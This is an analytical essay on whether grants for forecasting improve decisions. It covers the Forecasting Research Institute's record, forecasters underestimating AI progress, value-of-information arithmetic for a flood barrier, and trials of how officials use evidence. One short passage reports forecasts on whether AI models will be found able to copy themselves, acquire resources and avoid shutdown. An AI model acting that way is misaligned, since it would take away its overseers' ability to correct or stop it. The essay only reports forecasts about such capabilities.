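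He also argues that people already act on forecasts about AI. They choose careers according to when they expect very powerful systems, and the head of Anthropic has based policy arguments on such a prediction. Governments may soon spend billions of dollars on AI's economic effects, and economists will strongly influence how. If the institute records now what economists and other groups expect, officials can later see which group deserved their trust.

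The public evidence Rosenberg gives is mostly citations of the institute's research in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and major newspapers. These citations show that people read the research, which is necessary for it to influence decisions, but they don't show that anyone acted on it. He compares the institute with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure.

One commenter noticed that almost all of this defence is about AI, and concluded that the institute's work belongs to AI safety and has to compete with everything else in that field. Rosenberg broadly agreed. Most of the institute's funding has gone to projects on AI or on automating forecasting, and he thinks funders should judge the institute mainly on those projects. Coefficient Giving has in effect made the same choice by moving its remaining forecasting grants into other funds.

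### What an outsider can learn from confidential evidence

Rosenberg disclosed his conflict of interest at the start of his reply. Abramovitch told him that people with jobs in forecasting should assume they overrate it. That is good advice, but those people also know the most about the confidential work, so an outsider can't ignore what they say.

Even if everything Rosenberg says is true, it is only weak evidence that the institute improved important decisions. Suppose that before reading his reply, someone thought there was a 30% chance that the institute had improved an important decision. If it had, the chance that its head would claim to have "informed" important decisions might be 95%. But a well-connected institute that had improved nothing could truthfully make the same claim, since officials and companies often ask for advice and then ignore it. If the chance of the claim in that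 case is 80%, reading it should raise the 30% only to about 34%.

The claim is better evidence of access, since AI companies and security officials have many people asking for their time and gave some of it to the institute. The critic who gave the $10 million estimate had the impression that AI companies pay the institute for some forecasts. Payment would be stronger evidence than a meeting, although companies sometimes pay for advice that supports what they already planned to do.

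Access also doesn't show whether the influence was good. One commenter argued that superforecasters have greatly underestimated the risk of human extinction from AI, so their advice might have weakened companies' policies. Rosenberg replied that superforecasters and specialists have mostly agreed so far on biological and cyber risks. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because both groups underestimated AI progress.

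Funders can judge this better than the public can, because the institute has shown them its confidential case studies and asked them to assess the value. Their conclusions are hard to infer from their behaviour, since Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated fund but says it still makes some forecasting grants.

Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement, look at the evidence and change his mind if it was good enough. Such an arrangement could help a great deal, especially if the reviewer had no stake in the answer and could publish how many decisions they examined and how many would have gone differently. Someone from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested pooling what insiders know and making rough estimates. This person was confident that organisations with combined spending of more than $100 billion a year are interested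 in forecasts, but expected the vast majority to do nothing substantial with them.

Rosenberg also promised a fuller public account of the institute's impact, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The spring reply is therefore still the main statement of the institute's case.

### The tournament that helped prompt better AI tests

Rosenberg gives one example that outsiders can check in some detail. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities for disasters and many nearer events, and tried to persuade one another. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for new AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and offered $300,000 to $3 million per project. Rosenberg says the institute was told that the tournament played a role in this call.

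The text of the call supports him. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would help people resolve their disagreements about AI, and it used the tournament to show that existing tests could not do this. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a median probability of 7.5% that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups made almost the same forecasts for two popular benchmarks, expecting the best AI systems to score about 87% on one and 89% on the other by 2030. Since both groups expected scores near those levels, such results would have given neither a reason to change its mind.

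In a follow-up project, the two sides did differ on whether a testing organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group's median forecast was 28.3%, the sceptics' was 1%, and the sceptics said such a finding would make them more worried. This is a good reason to pay for harder and more realistic tests.

Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes used two of the grant-funded benchmarks, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A second call for proposals, described in Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered up to $5 million per grant and stayed open until April 2025.

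It is much less clear how much of this would have happened anyway. The call cites the tournament's results only in footnotes and gives several other motives, including the rapid progress of models like GPT-4 and a growing agreement among researchers that existing tests were inadequate. Open Philanthropy was also already a major funder of the institute, and the call thanks Ezra Karger for comments on a draft. Karger is the institute's director of research, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). There is nothing improper in this, but forecasting research can more easily influence a funder that already supports it than a minister who is indifferent to it. There is also no public evidence that the new tests changed a decision to release a model.

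The tournament was useful because it showed that two groups with very different fears agreed about the tests, which nobody could have known without asking both groups the same precise questions. The forecasts themselves were inaccurate, since AI systems went on to do much better on these benchmarks than the participants had expected. A funder who judged the tournament only by its Brier scores would have missed that agreement.

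### How forecasters did on AI

Most of the institute's work is about AI, so its forecasters' record on AI matters more than their record on elections or wars. The institute has published some unflattering results. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

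| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

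The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though no more accurate than extending the trend. Extending a trend costs almost nothing, but it only works when there is one, and many questions about untried policies have none.

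Participants who were more accurate on the tournament's short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about long-run disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that short-run accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose view of the long-term risks is more credible. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but many of the important decisions about AI may already have been made by then.

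Later forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

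The misses were often large. Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI systems would score 32% on the difficult FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

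These misses are correlated. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd admits placing many forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who expected the old pace to return would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue, so a dozen failed forecasts may reflect only one or two mistakes. Todd also chose the questions, many of them from Todd's own forecasts. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or economic growth by now.

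Still, this record weakens an important part of Rosenberg's case. He wants rigorous forecasts to serve as a check on dramatic claims about AI, but the people making those claims were closer to the truth about the speed of progress than the superforecasters were. An official who had relied on the superforecasters would have prepared too late.

Rosenberg calls the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress underwhelming. He says the institute would be much more useful if it could identify forecasters whom people should trust, which it is trying to do with a long-running panel of experts. He was also surprised by how few experts predict the kind of transformation AI company leaders describe, which leaves the institute with too few such forecasters to test the two views against each other fairly. He says he has "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether forecasting research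 will have enough impact in future.

### Scenarios instead of averages

Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, broadly agrees with Abramovitch about the usual kind of forecasting, in which many people spend a short time on a well-defined question and someone averages their answers. Lifland is more excited about long investigations by a few people who think deeply about a subject. Such investigations mainly produce new ways of thinking about a problem, and the specific numbers matter less.

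A scenario can help where a probability doesn't. An official who hears that there is a 20% chance of very powerful AI by 2028 still doesn't know what the months before it would look like. A scenario describes a possible sequence of events, such as companies keeping their best models for internal research, and the official can ask at each step what the government would do. Rosenberg also thinks that forecasts work best alongside detailed research, which often doesn't exist yet for the questions his institute asks.

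*AI 2027* has predicted the pace of events well. Todd calls it one of the most accurate predictions, and cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, although that estimate comes from the group that wrote it. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

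Abramovitch isn't persuaded, because he thinks the scenario's later predictions are so extreme that people who warn about AI will end up looking foolish. For instance, the scenario has a robot economy filling large parts of the oceans by early 2030, and he would bet that robots will occupy less than 20% of the oceans even at the end of 2032. Lifland gives Abramovitch about a two-thirds chance of winning that bet. He accepts that such a backlash is a real danger, but hopes readers will judge the scenario by its general direction.

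Lifland has a stake in scenarios, and one good scenario doesn't prove that the method works, because people tend to forget the ones that failed. Scenarios are also harder to score than probabilities, and the evidence that they have improved decisions is no better than it is for probability forecasts. *AI 2027* reached a large audience, but audience size, like a citation count, doesn't show that decisions improved.

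Lifland does expect ordinary forecasting to become more useful as very powerful AI gets closer, because the important questions will be easier to state precisely and there will be better trends to extend. Some forecasting also takes so little time that the case for stopping hardly applies. The organiser of a yearly survey of AI forecasts spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition, and guessed that helpers had spent another 20 to 60. The survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with people's expectations and who predicts it best, not to guide particular decisions. Despite the small amount of work involved, the organiser considered the decision to run it again borderline.

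### Accurate forecasts that leaders ignored

Siegel mostly agrees with Abramovitch that forecasting hasn't led to better decisions, but disagrees about the cause. In 2006 Siegel founded a company that ran prediction markets inside organisations, and in 2014 he founded another, Cultivate Labs. The two have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. After checking his records, Siegel wrote that clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results, and never because of the software, his team or the accuracy of the forecasts.

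The second problem helps to cause the first, since employees have little reason to keep making forecasts that nobody acts on. Siegel has watched organisations ignore strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, late launches, budget overruns and failures in customer service. Acting on them would have required managers to admit a mistake or give up some control over the decision. Managers welcomed forecasts that supported their plans and ignored the others.

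This is the largest body of practical experience anyone brought to the dispute, but it is one seller's account of why customers left. A client who found the forecasts mediocre might politely blame low participation. Siegel doesn't say how many clients cancelled or stayed, and he gives no figures for accuracy. He also doesn't show that the organisations would have done better if they had listened, although that seems likely when a forecast correctly warned of a late launch.

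Others have reached similar conclusions. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* cites research showing that policymakers often ignore predictions, and warns that a more accurate forecasting technique doesn't necessarily lead to better policy. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* criticizes forecasters for responding to the lack of demand by making their methods more complicated.

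If Siegel is right, funders have mostly paid for the wrong thing. Platforms, tournaments and benchmarks help to produce accurate forecasts, and they attract funding because they have clear deliverables. But another million dollars spent on accuracy would not have prevented any of his clients from cancelling their contracts. He would leave that work to universities and spend new money on getting organisations to use forecasts. Funders could pay for studies of the few organisations that have built forecasts into their decisions. They could also test advance commitments, such as a company agreeing in January to postpone its advertising if the forecast chance of a late launch rises above 40%. A manager who then ignores a forecast of 60% has to break an agreement in front of colleagues, which is harder than overlooking a number on a website.

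Siegel also recommends putting forecasts inside a broader analysis, because senior people think in terms of a few possible futures and pay little attention to a single probability such as 63%. This resembles Lifland's argument for scenarios. Siegel's company has been moving towards selling this kind of analysis, and he admits that it doesn't fully solve the problem of managers' incentives. There is little evidence yet that either remedy works, so small trials in organisations that have already agreed to take part would be a sensible first step.

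The progress of AI makes his advice more persuasive. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. But a separate contest on Metaculus gave a similar result, with human professionals ahead of the best bots by a margin far too small to be significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. If that happens, an organisation will be able to get a decent forecast on almost any question for very little money, and the main obstacle will be getting someone to act on it.

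However, Siegel's experience comes mostly from questions on which the forecasts were good enough. Forecasts of the speed of AI progress often weren't, and a government that had followed the superforecasters would have made worse decisions. So research on forecast accuracy is still worth funding for questions about AI itself. For the kind of question that Siegel's clients asked, a funder should want to know who has agreed to use a forecast before paying for a more accurate one.

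## How can a funder estimate what a tool is worth?

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something rather than before. If an official would do the same thing whatever a forecast showed, the forecast is worth nothing for that decision, however accurate it is. The forum post *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* similarly judges forecasts mainly by how actionable they are.

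### A worked example

A port can spend $10 million on a flood barrier that would fully prevent a $50 million loss. Without the barrier, the chance of that loss is 30%, so the port would lose 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million on average. That is more than the price of the barrier, so the port should buy it. The same is true whenever the chance of the loss is above 20%, because 20% of $50 million is $10 million.

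Now suppose a forecaster gives the port either a warning or an all-clear, and is right 80% of the time whether or not a flood is coming. These are the chances of each combination:

| | Flood coming | No flood coming |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24% | 14% |
| All-clear | 6% | 56% |

After a warning, the chance of a flood is 24/38, or 63%, and the port should buy. After an all-clear it is 6/62, or just under 10%, and the port should keep its money. If it follows this plan, it buys the barrier in 38% of cases and suffers an unprotected flood in 6%. Its expected cost is

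0.38 × $10m + 0.06 × $50m = $6.8m.

That is $3.2 million less than before, so the forecast is worth $3.2 million to a port that acts on it.

The warnings contribute nothing to this figure, because the port would have bought the barrier anyway. The all-clears save $10 million in 62% of cases, which is worth $6.2 million on average, and the floods they miss cost $3 million on average. In general, if *p* is the chance of the loss, *L* its size, *C* the price of the safeguard and *a* the chance that the forecast is right, a forecast is worth

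[*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]*C* − *p*(1 − *a*)*L*

to someone who would otherwise buy the safeguard. If the result is negative, they should ignore the forecast, and its value is zero.

Most forecasts also go unused. If one port in ten acts on them, the average value falls to $0.32 million per port, and a $1 million grant to produce them would have to cover at least four ports to pay for itself.

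A funder could try to improve on this by raising either accuracy or uptake. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% makes the forecast worth $5.1 million to a port that acts on it, or an average of $0.51 million per port at 10% uptake. Doubling uptake to 20% while accuracy stays at 80% raises the average to $0.64 million. If the two improvements cost the same, the funder should pay for uptake. But this depends on uptake being low. If 70% of ports already acted on the forecasts, raising accuracy to 90% would add $1.33 million per port, while persuading every remaining port to act would add only $0.96 million.

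### When an accurate forecast is worth nothing

If the chance of a flood starts at 60%, the same 80% forecast is useless. After an all-clear the chance is still 27%, which is above 20%, so the port should buy the barrier whatever the forecast. A port that skipped the barrier after an all-clear would be $1.6 million worse off on average than one that had no forecast.

The table gives the value of a forecast, in millions of dollars, to a port that makes the best use of it.

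| Chance of a flood before the forecast | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Forecasts are most valuable to a port whose decision is close, which here means one that initially puts the probability of a flood near 20%. A funder can cheaply find out how close a decision is by asking the people in charge what they plan to do and what probability would change their minds. The funder can also check any estimate of a forecast's value against the last column, which shows the value of a perfect forecast, because no forecast of this flood can be worth more than that.

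In the bottom row, at 60%, a forecast is worth nothing unless it is right more than about 86% of the time, so all of its value comes from raising accuracy from 80% to 90%.

The example oversimplifies uptake, because people don't ignore forecasts at random. Siegel's clients welcomed the forecasts that supported their plans. An official who fears the blame for a flood might buy the barrier whether the forecast is a warning or an all-clear. The official would seem to follow the forecast in the 38% of cases when it is a warning, but would gain nothing from it. A useful measure of uptake therefore counts only the cases in which the forecast went against the existing plan.

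The funder also has to compare the tool with whatever the port would use instead. If a free AI system already gives the port forecasts that are right 80% of the time, a new tool that is right 90% of the time is worth $1.9 million to a port that acts on it, not $5.1 million.

### What a funder can measure

For a real tool, a funder won't know these probabilities, but can collect evidence at several points between the forecast and its effects.

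| Level | What to record | Cost of measuring it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scores on questions with known answers | Low, apart from the wait for answers | The questions may not matter to anyone |
| Use | Readers, logins, meetings, citations | Low | People read many things they never act on |
| Changed beliefs | What officials expect before and after | Moderate, because someone has to survey them at the right time | The change may fade, or officials may say what the interviewer hopes to hear |
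| Changed decisions | What organisations did with the tool, and what similar ones did without it | High | Officials may credit the tool with a choice they had already made |
| Outcomes | Money saved, harm avoided | Very high, often over years | Luck can hide the effect |

Even a serious user of a tool may not be influenced much by it. The charity evaluator GiveWell collected forecasts in March and April 2025 of how far the US government would cut its spending on global health. The forecasters expected cuts of about 50%, with a range from 15% to 90%. GiveWell hoped the forecasts would help it decide where to put its money, but gave little weight to any particular number. It mainly concluded that large cuts were plausible. A funder could correctly count this as a use of forecasting, but the count wouldn't show whether GiveWell could have reached the same conclusion by reading the news.

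Changed decisions are much slower to measure, even for a simple policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), nine interviewers phoned Brazilian municipalities for ten months to find out whether they had begun sending reminder letters to taxpayers. The interviewers reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities.

People ultimately care about outcomes. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, argued on a Harvard Kennedy School panel in June 2026 that success in a disaster means the harm avoided, such as 4,000 deaths when there could have been 100,000. This is hard to measure because nobody observes how many people would otherwise have died.

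The port example shows how badly luck can distort results. In 6% of cases, a port that correctly follows good forecasts will skip the barrier and lose $50 million, and the forecaster will look incompetent. To be reasonably sure that the forecasts save money (an average saving two standard errors above zero), a funder would need results from about 55 ports if all of them acted on the forecasts. If only 10% acted on them, it would need about 590. Few funders will see that many similar decisions, so for rare and serious risks they will nearly always have to measure only beliefs or decisions and estimate the rest.

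### What happens when grantees are paid to raise a number

Citations are a reasonable sign of useful research as long as people cite a report because it helped them. They become less reliable once a funder bases grants on them, because a grantee can then raise its citation count without doing more good. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose a forecasting team has 100 working days. A confidential forecast for a government agency takes 20 days and gets no citations. A public forecast on a topic in the news takes five days and gets ten. If the team's next grant depends on citations, its best plan is to make 20 public forecasts and turn every agency away. Citations then rise to 200, and the funder may think the team is more useful than before.

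This problem could easily arise at the Forecasting Research Institute. Its head, Rosenberg, wrote in the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the institute has targets for increasing prominent citations of its work. Its confidential work does not count toward those targets.

The other levels have the same weakness. A team paid for accuracy can choose easy questions, and one paid for use can send out daily alerts and count each click. A team paid for changed beliefs has a reason to exaggerate how surprising its findings are, which does harm. Even the measure of changed decisions can be abused, since a friendly official can easily write a letter of thanks.

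A funder can limit the damage by choosing some of the questions itself and by having someone independent investigate a random sample of the claimed successes. It can also use the numbers mainly to learn which projects work, and avoid tying payments to any single number.

### Tracing how much spending forecasts move

In the same discussion, Eva Vivalt, a University of Toronto economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, made the most concrete proposal for measuring changed decisions, which was to start with an organisation's budget. A large organisation may use forecasts only in certain programmes, which handle part of its money. An evaluator can track those programmes and then ask how far the forecasts changed what they did.

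For example, an aid agency might spend $2 billion a year and consult forecasts in programmes that make up 5% of its budget, or $100 million. If the forecasts lead it to move 4% of that money, it moves $4 million. The agency would have spent the $4 million on something anyway, so the evaluator needs a third number, which is how much more good the money does in its new place. If it does 25% more, the forecasts were worth about $1 million that year.

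Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a big number, because people are very bad at estimating small percentages. If each of the three percentages in the example could be three times too high or too low, the true benefit could be anywhere from about $37,000 to $27 million. Grant applicants will tend to choose the higher numbers without noticing.

Vivalt shares the general suspicion but replied that the percentage here was a share of actual funding, not a probability. This is a good answer for the first number in the example, which the agency's finance office could look up, and a fair one for the second if the agency wrote down its plans before seeing the forecasts. It doesn't help with the third, which remains a judgement about how much good two programmes do.

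The objection is much stronger against claims about rare catastrophes. Someone might say that a forecasting tool reduces the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, and multiply by eight billion people to get 80,000 lives. If the true reduction were a hundred times smaller, the answer would be 800, and there is no record of past human extinctions to show which figure is closer. Small risks can be estimated well when there is enough data. An insurer with records of a million policies, for example, can estimate a one-in-a-thousand risk.

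Abramovitch proposed a similar calculation for the Forecasting Research Institute, multiplying the worth of each changed decision by how much more likely the institute made the change. If a better safeguard was worth $200 million and the institute raised the chance of it by two percentage points, its contribution was $4 million. The two points would be a guess, but a sceptic could see the guess and argue for a different number.

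### Citations, confidential cases and comparisons

Some organisations can't produce figures like these because their benefits are spread over many readers. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, Rosenberg argues that his institute is most fairly compared with publishers of public data, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, and with AI policy think tanks, such as GovAI. He has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate such groups, but thinks better evaluations are possible and would welcome closer comparisons.

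The standard a grant has to meet depends on what the funder compares it with. Almost any research group looks vague next to a malaria charity that can count nets and deaths. A forecasting group looks normal next to a think tank, but that doesn't show that either deserves money. Rosenberg also argues that it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of the billions of dollars that governments and philanthropies spend on AI policy on a clearer picture of the facts. But the same reasoning would support a grant to any group that studies AI policy, so a funder still needs some way to rank these groups.

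Citations can help a little with that ranking if the funder looks at how each one was used. A government report that takes its estimate of a risk from a forecast depends on the forecast more than a report that only lists it among forty references. A funder could ask a researcher to read 50 citations chosen at random and count how many would change the citing report's argument if removed. This would take a few days and be much more informative than the total number of citations.

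The Forecasting Research Institute shows its funders confidential case studies, which could in principle provide stronger evidence, but a grantee naturally presents its best cases. A funder can instead ask for a list of every forecast the grantee delivered to a decision-maker in a year and pick the cases itself. It can also give reviewers these cases along with similar files from a think tank and a data publisher, with the names removed, and ask which decisions would probably have gone differently without the organization's work.

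A funder can most easily examine its own decisions. Rosenberg says the institute has done commissioned research to inform grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. A grantmaker could write down the planned grants before opening such a report and compare them with the final ones. This takes about an hour and avoids most hindsight bias. The result may not apply to a busy ministry, though, which is less likely to use a forecast than a philanthropy that commissioned one.

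### Forecasting a grant's own effect

A funder usually wants an estimate before paying, and can ask forecasters what the grant would achieve. In an early experiment, *Predicting the value of small altruistic projects*, a handful of volunteers did this. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* suggests making such forecasts checkable by having forecasters predict what a team of evaluators would conclude about the project five years after it was funded. This gives the forecasters a definite answer to predict, but the evaluators will still have to judge what the project was worth, and will face all the difficulties above.

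The wording of the question can also mislead. In an example from *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, an employee asked the model Claude Opus 5 about the chance of an AI-caused event that does more than $1 billion of damage. The model's estimate was about 62% if the United States passed, before the end of 2026, a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI models, and about 8% if it didn't.

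The model's two estimates were reasonable as a measure of which events go together, but they don't help a policymaker decide whether to support a pause. It put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, with the explanation that Congress would probably pass one only after a great shock, which would itself make heavy damage likely. A policymaker might misread the estimates as showing that a pause would make a disaster nearly eight times more likely.

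Grants have the same problem. Projects that receive full funding may do better than those that receive none because funders picked the stronger teams. FutureSearch tries to avoid it by limiting the method to decisions that meet four conditions:

- One specific person is deciding.
- The decider supplies the relevant context.
- The decision will come soon.
- The decision is hard to reverse.

The company then tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker and to consider each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react to it.

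Grantmaking doesn't always meet these conditions, although FutureSearch thinks it does almost by definition. Committees make many grants and often pay them in instalments that they can stop. The company's evidence that the method works is also thin, consisting of its forecaster's record on ordinary questions and reasoning that resembles a good human adviser's. Neither tests whether the method can predict the difference funding makes, because each project receives only one amount. A funder could test this by choosing at random among proposals it finds equally good, then checking whether the funded ones did better by about as much as the forecasts predicted.

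*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes AI forecasts for 18 open grant proposals, each at three levels of funding. Impact was too hard to define, so the forecasts predicted whether influential members of the AI safety community would take up the work. Uptake is a sensible proxy for comparing research projects, but it would have worked badly for evaluating forecasting itself. Abramovitch's complaint there is that a community can enthusiastically adopt something that does little good.

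### Do officials act on evidence?

All these estimates depend on a figure for uptake, and randomised studies give some evidence about it. Most of these studies test how officials respond to research on whether a policy works, and few if any test how they respond to probability forecasts. In the 2026 forum discussion, Vivalt knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect organisations' decisions, but was working on one.

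Hjort and colleagues ran the most useful study for this purpose, because they measured whether presenting research to mayors changed policy. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research about tax reminder letters. Of those invited, 37.9% came. The researchers asked officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality sent reminders. About 32% of municipalities in the control group did, and attending the session raised the likelihood by about 10 percentage points.

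The result is encouraging but uncertain, since the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 21 points. The effect is also smaller per invitation funded, because most mayors did not attend. Each 100 invitations led to about four more municipalities with reminders. Officials' beliefs about the letters' effect were also about 20% closer to the research. The team could not observe whether residents paid more tax, so even this careful study measured effects one level short of outcomes. Reminder letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, and mayors might respond less to evidence for a costly or unpopular policy.

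*Improving Officials’ Use of Evidence* (Hoyos, Perez-Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment on a harder subject, in which Colombian municipal officials received information about programmes to reduce violence against women. The paper reports that the information raised the officials' estimates of the programmes' effectiveness by 3.7 percentage points and their willingness to implement them by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 4. The effects were larger when the evidence was strong and came with practical guidance. These are small changes in what officials said they would do. The trial's registration, *Barriers to the Adoption of Research*, also describes checking whether the promoted policies appear in the municipalities' security plans, which is a tougher test.

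### Do they prefer good evidence to bad?

Acting on evidence helps only if officials can tell when to trust it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 policymakers, aid workers and researchers, recruited through workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and at the banks' headquarters. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, saw new results chosen at random, and revised their probabilities. They revised them more in response to good news than to equally strong bad news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the results were, although that finding was noisier.

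In a simulation of reading six studies, the errors added up until the typical participant expected an effect about 9% larger than correct use of probability theory would imply, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than policymakers'.

Vivalt and Coville also let 308 of the participants divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one person's choice. Showing people results that were one percentage point better raised the share for cash transfers by 7.1 points, from an average of about 36%. Less precise results lowered it by 8.4 points. So people used the evidence when dividing the money and took its precision into account, though probably less than they should have.

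In a further experiment, 877 online workers could spend tokens on information before making a guess for a bonus. The most precise information was worth about 40 tokens on average, but the workers offered 22. The least precise was worth about 5, and they offered 17. The workers were not officials, but the result suggests that payment may be a poor measure of a tool's value. Paying customers show that a tool has a market, but they may pay too much for a poor forecast and too little for a good one.

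Elected politicians have similar trouble. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors from six Western democracies. The politicians treated weak evidence as less informative, but when the claimed effect was large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that varied several features of the evidence at once. The size of the effect and the feasibility of the programme influenced policymakers' recommendations, but the research method, sample size and statistical significance hardly mattered.

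A funder should therefore not assume that a more accurate tool will win users from a less accurate one. A confident forecast of something dramatic may attract more attention than a careful one, and a funder who judges tools by how much they change beliefs would then favor the confident forecast.

Training may increase policymakers' demand for evidence. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) recruited 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for a two-hour online course. The politicians picked a date without knowing the topic, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a course on using evidence or one on citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved their understanding of statistics and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political incentives still affected how they used it. The researchers registered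 the trial in July 2026, well after it had finished, so the registration offers little protection against selective reporting.

Unwelcome results may also reduce demand for further evidence. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes policymakers who learned that a widely used programme didn't work. They correctly lowered their opinion of the programme, but then wanted fewer experiments. A funder who measured only changed beliefs would count this as a success, even though the same people might be less willing to buy the next forecast.

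### What uptake figure should a funder use?

The best starting point is *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024), which followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. Each trial had tested a small change to a letter or email, for instance to get more people to pay a fine on time. The cities adopted only 27% of the changes, even though they had helped to design them and the changes cost little. The paper also lists other studies of actual adoption, in firms as well as governments, where the rate ranges from zero to 54%.

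The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had appeared to make things worse. Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases (67%) where they had, compared with 6 of 52 cases (12%) where the trial required a new message. Existing messages weren't randomly assigned, so an unmeasured difference could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained about as large after the researchers controlled for many features of the cities and trials.

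Academics and staff of behavioural-science units forecast the overall adoption rate quite well, at 32%, but they expected a gap of only 11 percentage points, and the real gap was 55. That error is a reason to distrust forecasts, even from experts, that compare one grant's uptake with another's.

Because adoption was low, the results the cities were trying to improve rose by only about 0.9 percentage points on average. They would have risen by 2.7 points if the cities had adopted every change that worked. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt more of the successful changes, employees said that priority from their leaders would be a key help and that stronger evidence would be among the least helpful.

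Applying the rates from these cities to the port example gives a rough estimate. If a port has no existing process that uses flood forecasts, and uptake is 12%, an 80% forecast is worth about $0.38 million. Raising accuracy to 90% increases that to $0.61 million. If the port already makes a yearly flood plan and the forecast replaces a number in it, uptake might be about 67%, and even the 80% forecast would be worth about $2.1 million. Changing a number in a flood plan may be harder than changing the wording of a letter, especially if the new number means cancelling a barrier. But a funder can ask any applicant which existing document or meeting the forecast would go into, and the answer may affect the estimate more than the applicant's accuracy record.

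## What do experiments show about which tools work?

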